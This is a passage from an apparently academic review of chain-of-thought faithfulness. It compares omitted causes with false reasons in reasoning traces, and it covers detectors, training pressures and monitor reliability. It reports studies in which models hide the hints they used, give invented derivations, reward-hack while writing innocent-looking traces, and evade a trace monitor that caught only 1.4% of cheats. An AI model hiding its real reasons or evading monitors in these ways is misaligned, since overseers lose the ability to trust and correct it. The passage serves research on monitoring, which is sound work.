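Lindsey and colleagues used model internals to expose a false step that would have been very hard to catch by reading. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Anyone who knew how the researchers had set up the model could tell from the text alone that this particular claim was false.

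In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so even a reader with a calculator might have accepted the model's value. But the graph of the model's features showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the planned multiplication by 5. The model had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. The researchers confirmed that the features involved mattered by suppressing them, which moved the model's response away from 0.8.

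"4/5 → 0.8" seems to be the original researchers' name for a feature inside the model, but Barez and colleagues quote it as part of the model's written derivation when they retell this case. This matters because a reader who saw that division in the trace would not have needed to examine the model's internals.

The trace omits the influence of the user's answer and misrepresents where 0.8 came from. Detecting the omission didn't require access to the model's internals. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one, and any tester who can edit the prompt could have run the same test. The researchers used the internals to show how the model had produced the false step. They traced the number to its real source, which gave them positive evidence and avoided the difficulty of proving that a cosine calculation had no effect. Often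 the best way to prove a stated reason false is to find the cause that the trace left out.

The researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find, though, and an auditor starting without a suspicion would have a harder job. Their graph also doesn't explain why the model adopted the user's answer.

### Detectors that use internals

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automate this kind of inspection. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, compares a model's internal computation with its written sentences:

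1. In each sentence, it selects a few words where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed.
2. It traces the internal features that led to those words, which gives a small circuit for the sentence.
3. It turns each circuit into a list of numbers and links the sentences into a graph.
4. It builds a second graph in the same way from the model's internal representation of the written sentences.
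5. It measures the distance between the two graphs and flags the trace if the distance is large.

The distance combines content mismatch, which is how far each written sentence differs from the circuit behind it, and structural mismatch, which is how differently the sentences connect in the two graphs. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more strongly with content mismatch (0.58) than with structural mismatch (0.22). Spurious reasoning chains, whose steps only seem connected, showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.61 for structure and 0.24 for content.

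The labels don't support treating these as separate signatures of misrepresentation and omission, because they come from FaithCoT-Bench, where the most common sign in both categories is a kind of omission. The detector may have detected an internal counterpart to the distinction the experts drew between those categories, which differs from the distinction between misrepresentation and omission.

The labels also have a deeper problem, because the experts based them on the text alone. A detector trained on these labels learns to use the model's internals to find what readers had already found without them. If a trace hid the effect of a hint and the experts judged it faithful, the detector learns to judge it faithful too.

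The detector's advantage over a text judge is also unclear. Its paper leaves out the stronger of the two judges in the original benchmark. The table compares their F1 scores on traces from Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of unfaithful traces a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Questions | Stronger text judge | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 | 60.8 |
| Common misconceptions | 69.7 | 71.5 |
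| Maths | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 79.7 |

The text judge is far better on logic. The other differences are small and may not mean much, since the detector needs some of the traces for training and the two papers may report scores on different traces. Another table in the CIE-Scorer paper gives 79.7 for maths and 72.2 for biology, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two sets somewhere.

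Simpler methods give some evidence that a model's internal states contain information that the text judge misses. Angdembay and colleagues trained basic classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of two models. On Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, where every metric had failed, a probe separated honest mistakes from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of about 0.67. Its scores barely correlated with the judge's (0.05), and combining the two modestly improved detection, but this test covered only 144 traces. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the clear result was on right answers instead. In both models, probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong answers, or vice versa.

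Barez and colleagues suggest a way to get better labels. Researchers would use internal tests to find traces whose steps produced the answer, pair them with plausible traces whose steps did not, and train a verifier to tell them apart. Running the verifier would need much less compute than running the internal tests. It is still unknown whether what the verifier learned would hold up on new questions.

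### How far the asymmetry holds

| Access | Omission | Misrepresentation | Cost | False-alarm risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Shows some gaps in the argument, but rarely a missing cause | Shows contradictions and false facts, but rarely a false reason | One reading or model call per trace | High: people flagged 15.5% of clean chains, and model judges 20–50% depending on the prompt |
| Changed inputs | Proves the influence of any factor the tester thinks to change | Can suggest that a stated factor did not matter | About ten runs for a strong influence, and dozens for a null result | Low for omission after correcting for chance switches; high for misrepresentation, because redundancy can hide a real cause |
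| Model internals | Can reveal a route that nobody suspected | Can trace a stated step to its real source | The model's weights, tools built for that model, and expert time | Moderate: the tools miss part of the computation, and trained detectors inherit errors in their labels |

A reader who has only the text can detect misrepresentation more easily than omission when the fault can be checked against the argument or the world. This difference mostly disappears for the failures that make a trace unfaithful, because the text can look normal whether it omits a real cause or gives a false reason. The exceptions are claims that conflict with what the reader knows about the system, such as a claim to have used a calculator when the system had none.

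When the tester can change the inputs, omissions are harder to find than misrepresentations but easier to prove. Examining the model's internals narrows both gaps. The graph for 36 + 59 revealed a rough estimate that the model had not mentioned, and the cosine case revealed where a stated number came from. But a calculation missing from the graph may still have taken place, so proving that a stated step did nothing remains harder than proving that an unstated step occurred.

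Most testers can rerun a model but can't inspect its internals, so the number of runs a test needs matters. With 120 runs, the council's tester could use ten on the original file and ten on each of eleven suspected influences, which is enough to detect any influence that nearly always changes the choice of firm. The same 120 runs would cover only two of the trace's stated reasons, at 59 runs each, and redundancy could still hide the effect of either one.

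## How training produces each failure

A tester with a limited number of runs can use them better if she knows which failure a model's training is likely to have produced. Developers usually train a reasoning model in stages. They train it to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then to imitate worked solutions, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each stage can contribute to both omission and misrepresentation, though usually to one more than the other.

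### Parallel computation and unwritten reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that omission starts with the architecture. A language model runs many computations in parallel but writes its trace one sentence at a time. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise a line of the 8 times table and work out the division at the same time, but its trace will probably describe only one of these routes. The same design gives models redundant routes, so a written step may have no effect on the answer.

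Barez and colleagues concede that much of the evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. The argument also explains why a model misdescribes how it added 36 + 59 better than it explains why a model leaves out a hint. A rough estimate that runs alongside a last-digit lookup is hard to put into words, but a model can report a hint in one short sentence, such as "the professor suggested B." Architecture also can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a professor's opinion far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did. The two models share a base model, so the difference must come from later training.

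Better pretraining lets a model leave more of its reasoning out of the trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and the ability to reason without a trace are strongly correlated. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers can increase unwritten reasoning without intending to.

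OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, according to a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems estimated to take about 6 minutes or less. In the AISI paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

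A model that can solve a problem without writing could leave its real working out of the trace, or fill the trace with working it did not need. It won't necessarily do either. Brauer and colleagues compared written working with dots and found that a model may still rely on its trace when it writes one. OpenAI likewise treats unwritten reasoning as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

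### Imitating explanations

Models learn what an explanation looks like from explanations that people wrote, and nothing in the training requires a model's explanation to match the method it used. We should therefore expect misrepresentation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying, but it had used a different method.

The training objective shows why. When a model learns from worked solutions, training maximises

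log P(trace | question) + log P(answer | trace, question)

The second term includes the question as well as the trace. A model can therefore improve its score by learning to get the answer directly from the question, even while it is still learning to write the steps.

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) observed this in small models they trained from scratch on invented facts, such as people's heights. To say which of three people was tallest, a model had to write the three heights and then the name. The test questions were about people whose heights had appeared in training but who had never featured in a question of this kind. At regular points during training, the researchers measured the share of responses in which the answer was right but the trace was wrong.

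The gap between correct answers and correct traces was near zero early in training, when the models could produce neither. It widened as answers improved faster than traces, then closed late in training. Harder tasks had a larger gap that took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models learned a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the steps, and they warn that stopping training too early may leave a model relying on the shortcut.

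The gap is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, though, because it compares the trace with the facts, not with the model's computation. Suppose Bob is 72 inches tall and the others are 65 and 68. A model that writes 71 for Bob and then picks him as the tallest has a wrong trace and a right answer, but the answer may well have come from the trace. A guess among three names will also be right a third of the time. In a second task, sorting people by height, the answer could earn partial credit but the full response had to be perfect, so a correct trace followed by a partly correct order also widened the gap. Some of the gap is therefore ordinary error, and measuring how much would require editing the heights in the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

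The closed gap also doesn't prove that the trace now contributes to the answer. When the researchers looked for internal states that were critical to the answer, they found no clear pattern in the models trained to write traces for these two tasks. In a third task, where a model had to find the one person who met two conditions, the written steps were right 93% of the time and the answers were right 1% of the time, so a model can learn to write the right steps without learning to use them.

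### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically scores the final answer. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and one that omits it get the same score if both end in B, so the reward does not favour mentioning it. A comment on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a LessWrong post about models that had learned to follow rules they could not state well, similarly says that writing "I know the rules" would not be expected to increase the reward.

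This predicts omission, but only weakly, because nothing in the reward discourages mentioning hints. A model that already mentions hints should keep doing so under such training, but it can start using hints more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual finding as an increase in reliance on hints without a proportional increase in disclosure. If a model goes from using 100 hints to using 400 and still mentions 40, its mention rate falls from 40% to 10%, although it has not become any less inclined to mention them. This may partly explain Anthropic's most extreme result, in which models almost always exploited hints and mostly did not mention doing so.

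Developers often penalize length because long traces are expensive, and this gives the model an incentive to leave things out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers in fewer words. Another model then rated the traces from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning they contained and how easy they were to follow. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths. These drops are modest. The ratings also reflect only gaps that a reader can notice in the text, so they don't show whether the shorter traces left out more of the real causes of the model's answers.

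### How a cue can steer a trace that never names it

The "nudged reasoning" hypothesis, from the Alignment Forum post of that name, is that when training rewards only answers, traces contain sentences that help the model get answers right. Naming a hint rarely helps, so the model rarely does it. But the hint is still in the prompt and can influence each choice the model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check. For example, a sentence that supports the hinted answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it.

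Small biases like this add up. A trace might have 101 sentences, each independently favouring either B or its rival, with the majority deciding the answer. If each sentence is equally likely to favour either, B wins half the time. If a hint raises each sentence's chance of favouring B to 55%, B wins about 84% of the time, though no single sentence would look odd to a reader.

The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They collected traces that reached a wrong answer suggested by a professor in the prompt but didn't mention the suggestion. They then pasted the opening of each trace into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model continue it 100 times. The model generally reached the professor's answer more often when they pasted more sentences, as one would expect if the influence builds up gradually. Traces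 written with a hint in the prompt also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to revise claims that supported the hinted answer. In informal tests, even leading models that could answer a question on their own often accepted the flawed argument in the trace.

If this is right, a typical silent trace contains an argument that did lead to the answer, but omits what biased the argument. The hypothesis also explains Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a trace which never mentions a hint can still push the model towards the hinted answer after the hint is removed.

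Truncation tests are evidence against the hypothesis that sentences appear in a trace because they help the model reach the right answer. On some of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, most of the text had no visible effect on the answer. Proponents of the hypothesis reply that a check can be useful even if it usually confirms the first guess. Suppose checking corrects the answer in one problem out of 20 and leaves the rest unchanged. Training on correct answers would then favour checking, but a truncation test would find no effect in 19 of 20 traces.

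This reply works for questions the model could have got wrong. It works less well for "2 + 2 = ?", about which a reasoning model may also write at length. The proponents accept that such text is probably just a product of training. The model has learned to write deliberation because it helps on hard problems, and it still does so on easy ones. Nudging therefore explains omissions on hard questions fairly well, but the same training also causes misrepresentation by leaving idle steps in the traces for easy questions.

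### Rewarding explanations that convince

In preference training, a second network, called a reward model, scores whole responses as a stand-in for human judges, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model scores the text without access to the computation that produced it, so a convincing false account of that computation can score as high as a true one.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what happens when honesty conflicts with getting a good score. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths questions with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In a second test, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about a worker, such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the job. The reward model gave correct maths answers lower scores when the response admitted using the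 book. The researchers then had Llama generate up to 16 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: responses that acknowledge the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: responses that acknowledge the job | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The higher accuracy in the maths test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model that scores correct answers higher would raise accuracy even if the model used the book no more than before. Ferreira and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by comparing results with and without it, and in the maths test the gap they report shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0 as the number of responses grew. The pronoun test fits their conclusion much better, since the gap widened from 7.6 points to 20.9 while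 acknowledgements rose by only 7 points. They also trained the model on the reward model's preferences, and in seven of eight comparisons its apparent reliance on the cue grew while its acknowledgement of the cue grew less or fell.

All of these figures measure omission. The omission is more misleading here than in an ordinary hint test, because a model that was told not to use the solutions and then writes out a tidy derivation appears to have obeyed. But Ferreira and colleagues did not test whether the derivation had produced the answer. The claim that such rewards favour false reasons is an inference from how the reward model works, but a reasonable one, since a false reason that reads well will score higher than a true one that shows the model broke the rules.

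### Penalising unwanted thoughts

Developers can also score the trace itself. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues included a monitor's assessment of the trace in the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while carrying out harmful strategies.

Google reported a similar result in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, the reward could depend on what the trace contained. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend) became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the trace, mentions stayed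 roughly constant.

That comparison is the best evidence here that giving a model a reason not to disclose differs from merely giving it no reason to disclose. The remaining disclosures also seem to have become briefer or vaguer. If hacks rose by about 26% and the share mentioned in the trace fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, the number of disclosed hacks fell by only about 10%, far less than the fall in hacking-related words.

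Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write code that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its trace. The version they selected cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats.

It is harder to tell whether the result in these cases is omission or misrepresentation. Google's figures show only that mentions became less frequent, and "harmless-looking" could describe a trace with either failure. But a trace for a coding task has to contain something, so when a plan to cheat disappears, text about solving the task properly will often replace it. If the code did not come from that text, the trace misrepresents how the code was produced as well as omitting the plan to cheat. A tester could check by corrupting that text and seeing whether the code changes.

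Training may put pressure on a trace even if the developer never scores it, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer. A model trained to avoid a subject in its answers may also avoid it in its traces. Anwar and colleagues accept that indirect pressure can reshape a trace, but the comparison run at Google shows that rewarding behaviour alone does not always remove disclosures. The risk is presumably greater when training makes answers sound innocent than when it only makes them correct. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice", which addresses direct scoring but not this indirect pressure.

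### Leaving content out on instruction

Penalties change a model's trace more easily when the model can control what it writes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can each increase a model's control over its trace. They expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

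AISI tested this control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models given an explicit instruction, and AISI gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use. Control also has not risen steadily with each release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of it than all current models, although nobody knew this at the time because the test did not yet exist.

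Omission is easier for a model that can reason without writing or control what its trace contains. The first ability means it doesn't need to write down an incriminating step, and the second lets it leave out a step that would normally appear. GPT-6 Astra may already show this effect. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Either ability, or both, could explain the drop.

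### Training models to disclose

The most direct remedy is to reward or demonstrate the sentence that the trace leaves out. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this with verbalisation fine-tuning, described in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before reinforcement learning, they train a model on traces that acknowledge the influence of cues such as a professor's opinion. During reinforcement learning, the model sees cues that were absent from the fine-tuning and that point to wrong answers with a high reward. The method aims to make the model acknowledge that it is exploiting the cues, rather than to stop it from doing so.

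*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary from Scale AI, the company behind the research, reports that transparency rose from 11% to 94%. This is a large effect, and because the test used new cues, the model probably hadn't just memorised which hints to report. But the new cues were also planted and pointed to an answer, so the result doesn't show that the model would report an influence it can't find in the prompt, such as a slight preference for formal writing in loan applications.

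Other researchers have tried to make the trace reflect the computation. According to Barez and colleagues, Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies during training, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer.

Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about whether the solution in the math book had influenced the answer. They replaced the solution with an unrelated one, asked the question again, and told the reward model whether the answer changed. If it did, the original solution had probably influenced it. The tendency to give misleading explanations fell in both of their tests. The added information helps the reward model detect concealed rule-breaking that it used to miss, but a response that admits using the solution still admits breaking a rule. The model's best option is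 to stop using the solution, so the method may reduce omissions mainly by leaving nothing to disclose.

Anwar and colleagues train the trace to be informative about the output, without telling the model what to disclose. For each prompt, they sample several traces with their outputs and give each pair the reward

(1 / length of output) × [log P(output | prompt, own trace) − log average P(output | prompt, trace)]

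where the average runs over all the traces sampled for that prompt. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket comes to log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the bracket is zero, because the particular trace made no difference. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also limits how far the outputs that follow a given trace can change, so that the model can't easily invent a private code.

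This should work well against idle reasoning, since a trace that has no effect on the output earns nothing. It does much less to reveal a hidden cause. A trace that a hint has steered can be highly informative about the answer and earn a good reward without a word about the hint. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which proposes the same objective, states the general limit as an equation:

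I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

Here X is the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and Y the property of the output that a monitor is meant to detect, such as whether code cheats. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Training raises the left-hand side, but the increase could be entirely in the last term, which covers everything about the output except Y. In the paper's experiments, monitors were generally more accurate when traces were more informative.

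Anwar and colleagues recovered 56.3% of the lost score on science questions in the model they had trained to write shorter traces, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. They recovered 23.6% on competition maths, which was not part of the training. They also retrained the model that had learned to evade its monitor, both with and without the limit on how outputs could change.

| Model | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that really work | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
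|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where the model keeps its behaviour and describes it openly, from "replacement", where it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. Out of 1,000 solutions, retraining with the limit raised the number of cheats the monitor caught from about 12 to 99 and cut the number it missed from about 851 to 167. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less (replacement) rather than disclosing more (revelation).

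### Whether curing omission can teach false disclosures

A model that is rewarded for saying "the professor's opinion influenced me" may learn to say it whenever a prompt contains a professor. When the opinion made no difference, that sentence is a false attribution, and training has replaced an omission with a misrepresentation.

The 94% reported for verbalisation fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how often a model discloses a real influence. If a cue decides the answer in 200 of 1,000 hypothetical prompts, a model with a 94% disclosure rate will correctly report the cue's influence 188 times. If it also credits the cue in 20% of the other 800 cases, 160 of its 348 disclosures will be false, which is nearly half. A model that credited the cue every time would score 100%, but readers couldn't use its disclosures to tell which answers the cue had decided.

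The false alarms in Anwar and colleagues' experiment show that the worry is realistic, though they don't prove it. Without the limit, the monitor flagged 20.1% of the solutions that were not cheats. If that rate applies to every such solution, only about a quarter of the monitor's flags were correct, compared with about 78% with the limit in place. The monitor read only the trace, so either it misunderstood innocent reasoning or the traces described cheating that did not happen. Only the second would be a false disclosure, and the rates don't distinguish the two. The results also varied a lot between training runs. Mehta's finding is more direct evidence of false disclosure, since models prompted to look for hints often reported hints that were not there, but the instructions caused this, not training.

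Anyone who trains a model to disclose should therefore also test it on prompts with no cue and on prompts with a cue that reruns have shown to make no difference. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests on cues that the model did not see during fine-tuning, which is the right starting point. The same reruns could also supply the reward. The model would be rewarded for naming a cue only if removing that cue changed the answer, and penalized for naming one that had no effect. This would require several extra runs for each training example. It would also miss some real influences, because removing a cue may not change the answer when something else in the prompt leads to the same one, and the model might learn to stop reporting those influences.

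## How much each failure matters for relying on a trace

Training a model to disclose more can replace omissions with false disclosures. Whether that is an improvement depends on which failure does more harm, which in turn depends on what a reader wants to infer from the trace, because each failure prevents a different inference.

### What each failure still lets a reader conclude

In the invented loan case, four of the ten items in the applicant's file caused the refusal: income, debt, postcode and a branch manager's note. One trace listed only income. If the applicant knew this trace had gaps but no false reasons, she could conclude that her income had counted, but she couldn't rule anything else out. Another trace listed all ten items. If she knew it was complete but padded, she could rule out anything not on the list, but she couldn't tell which of the ten had counted.

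| | Trace only omits | Trace only misrepresents | Trace does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor the trace states | Counted | May not have counted | May not have counted |
| A factor the trace leaves out | May have counted | Did not count | May have counted |

A reader rarely knows that a trace has only one of the two failures, so she needs a test before drawing either conclusion.

Barez and colleagues judge how usable a trace remains under each of their failure modes. They call bias-driven rationalisation "actively misleading", because the trace describes a different decision process from the one the model used. They consider silent error correction "partially useful", because the answer is right even if the reasoning leading to it is wrong. They rate latent shortcuts "useful under validation", because the trace is "lossy, not false".

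This looks like a ranking with false statements at the bottom, but it doesn't compare omission and misrepresentation separately. They say bias-driven rationalisation also violates completeness, so the mode they judge most harshly has both faults. The more lenient judgments also help a reader less than they seem to. If a trace gives two different hypotenuses for a triangle, a reader who doesn't already know the perimeter can't tell which one to believe. Validating a trace that hides a latent shortcut requires access to the model, which many readers don't have.

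Zaman and Srivastava's more lenient view, that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether a particular factor influenced the model's answer.

### Whether omission removes the signal

It can be argued that omitting a cause is clearly worse than adding irrelevant reasons, at least for monitoring. A monitor searches the trace for signs of a harmful cause, and however good it is, it can't find a cause that the trace leaves out. If the trace states the cause among irrelevant reasons, the monitor can still find it but has more text to search.

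The argument holds for a monitor that sees only the trace and reacts only to an explicit mention, but most monitors see more. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by what an overseer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, and AISI describes a typical setup in which one AI agent reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and its trace doesn't mention it, the monitor can still see the deletion. Omission does more damage when the action looks normal and only the motive is wrong, as when an agent recommends a supplier because of an instruction in a document.

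Added reasons can do more than dilute the signal. Irrelevant text makes a monitor's job harder without favouring either verdict, but an innocent-looking reason makes the monitor more likely to judge an action harmless. If the agent writes "this test duplicates another one", the monitor may dismiss a deletion that it would have flagged if the trace had given no reason. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss misbehaviour when there is little evidence of it outside the reasoning.

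When a model omits a cause, it also tends to give another reason in its place. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found this by comparing training stages of OLMo-3, an open model, on questions with a planted wrong answer. After training on worked examples, the model often derived the right answer, noticed the conflict and wrote that it was giving in. After preference training, it followed the planted answer less often, but when it did, it tended to look for a derivation that led to that answer and present the result as its own insight. This finding comes from reading transcripts of one model family, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. But a monitor reading the later traces would face both a missing cause and a false reason, which the signal argument treats as alternatives.

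### What a clean trace is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much each failure costs. Suppose that a bad factor, such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's brochure, influences 1% of an agent's decisions. When it does, the trace mentions its influence 25% of the time, which is how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in Anthropic's tests. When it doesn't, the trace mentions it anyway 1% of the time. If p is the share of decisions that the factor influences, m the rate of true mentions and f the rate of false ones, then

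risk after a mention = pm / (pm + (1 − p)f)

risk after a clean trace = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Out of 100,000 decisions, the factor influences 1,000, and 250 of their traces mention it. Of the other 99,000 traces, 990 mention it falsely. Of the 1,240 traces that mention the factor, 250 are therefore correct, so a mention is very informative, raising the probability that the factor influenced the decision from 1% to about 20%. Of the 98,760 traces that don't mention the factor, 750 come from decisions it influenced, so the absence of a mention lowers that probability by only about a quarter, to about 0.76%.

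If the model mentions the factor 90% of the time instead, a clean trace leaves a risk of about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was. Omission should be taken seriously because reducing it gives a clean trace its value.

| True mentions that the monitor acts on | False mentions | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 20% | 0.76% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
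| 10% | 1% | 9% | 0.91% |

The third row shows what happens if the training that raised disclosure to 90% also raised false disclosures to 5%. A clean trace is about as reliable as before, but a disclosure is now correct only 15% of the time. Omissions therefore mainly reduce how much a reader can rely on a clean trace, while false disclosures mainly affect how far a disclosure can be trusted.

The last row adds misleading reasons to the original example. The traces still mention the factor in 250 of the 1,000 affected decisions, but 150 of those mentions come with an explanation that makes the factor seem harmless, such as calling the brochure's instruction a useful summary of its contents. If the monitor accepts those explanations, it acts on only the other 100 and loses 60% of the signal, even though the traces omit nothing they stated before. The signal argument does not account for this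 case. If all 250 mentions had such explanations, the effect would be the same as complete omission.

A misleading reason can also make a clean trace look better than it is. Suppose 500 of the 750 silent traces from affected decisions give a convincing innocent reason, and so do half of the 98,010 clean traces from unaffected ones. The risk that a decision with such a reason was affected is then 500 in 49,505, or about 1%, the same as before the reader saw the trace. If she assumed that convincing reasons were ten times as common in clean traces from unaffected decisions as in those from affected ones, she would put the risk at about 0.08%, roughly a thirteenth of the true figure. She would avoid this mistake if she knew the real frequencies, but few readers do.

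All of these numbers are invented except the 25%, which comes from tests that planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Models may mention real misconduct more or less often than that.

### Complete explanations and truthful ones

Researchers compared the two failures in user studies long before reasoning models existed. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations from a program, with explanations on paper. They varied the explanations' completeness ("the whole truth"), meaning how much of the program each one covered, and their soundness ("nothing but the truth"), meaning how accurately each one described what it covered. (Barez and colleagues instead use "soundness" to mean good reasoning.) After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had chosen it.

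In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people whose explanations were both complete and truthful achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Those with complete but much simplified explanations came second on average and found the explanations most worth the effort, but three of them gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. Truthful but incomplete explanations left people with some of the worst understanding. The researchers concluded that completeness matters more than truthfulness.

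The finding doesn't transfer well to reasoning traces, both because the sample was tiny and because the explanations differed from those a language model writes. The program picked songs by combining 100 decision rules over features such as tempo and loudness. The least truthful explanation replaced them with a single rule about one feature, fitted to imitate the program's choices. That explanation left out most of the features, so it was an omission as much as a misrepresentation, and no participant saw a reason that the researchers had invented. Participants could also notice the simplification, and one complained that the explanation kept going back to loudness. A language model writes a new reason for each case, so its readers don't get this clue.

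Newer studies suggest that readers still rely on a trace when they miss its errors. When Park and colleagues planted errors in moral reasoning, people who missed an error rated the verdict and the system almost as highly as people who read a chain without errors. Those who spotted one gave much lower trust ratings, averaging 1.99 out of 7 against 3.12. Participants missed the error and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of trials with omissions, 14.5% with contradictions and 13.0% with hallucinations.

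Omission looks about twice as dangerous on those figures, almost entirely because people notice it less often. They missed about 61% of the omissions but only about a third of the other errors. When they missed an error, high reliance followed in about 45% of cases for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for hallucinations, so an unnoticed omission was no more persuasive than an unnoticed false statement. Readers are probably also bad at noticing false reasons that contain only true facts, so they may well rely on those just as much.

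Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested real traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people science and maths problems from a hard Indian entrance exam, together with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school and could follow the subject, but mostly couldn't solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

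| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them see how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Separate arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

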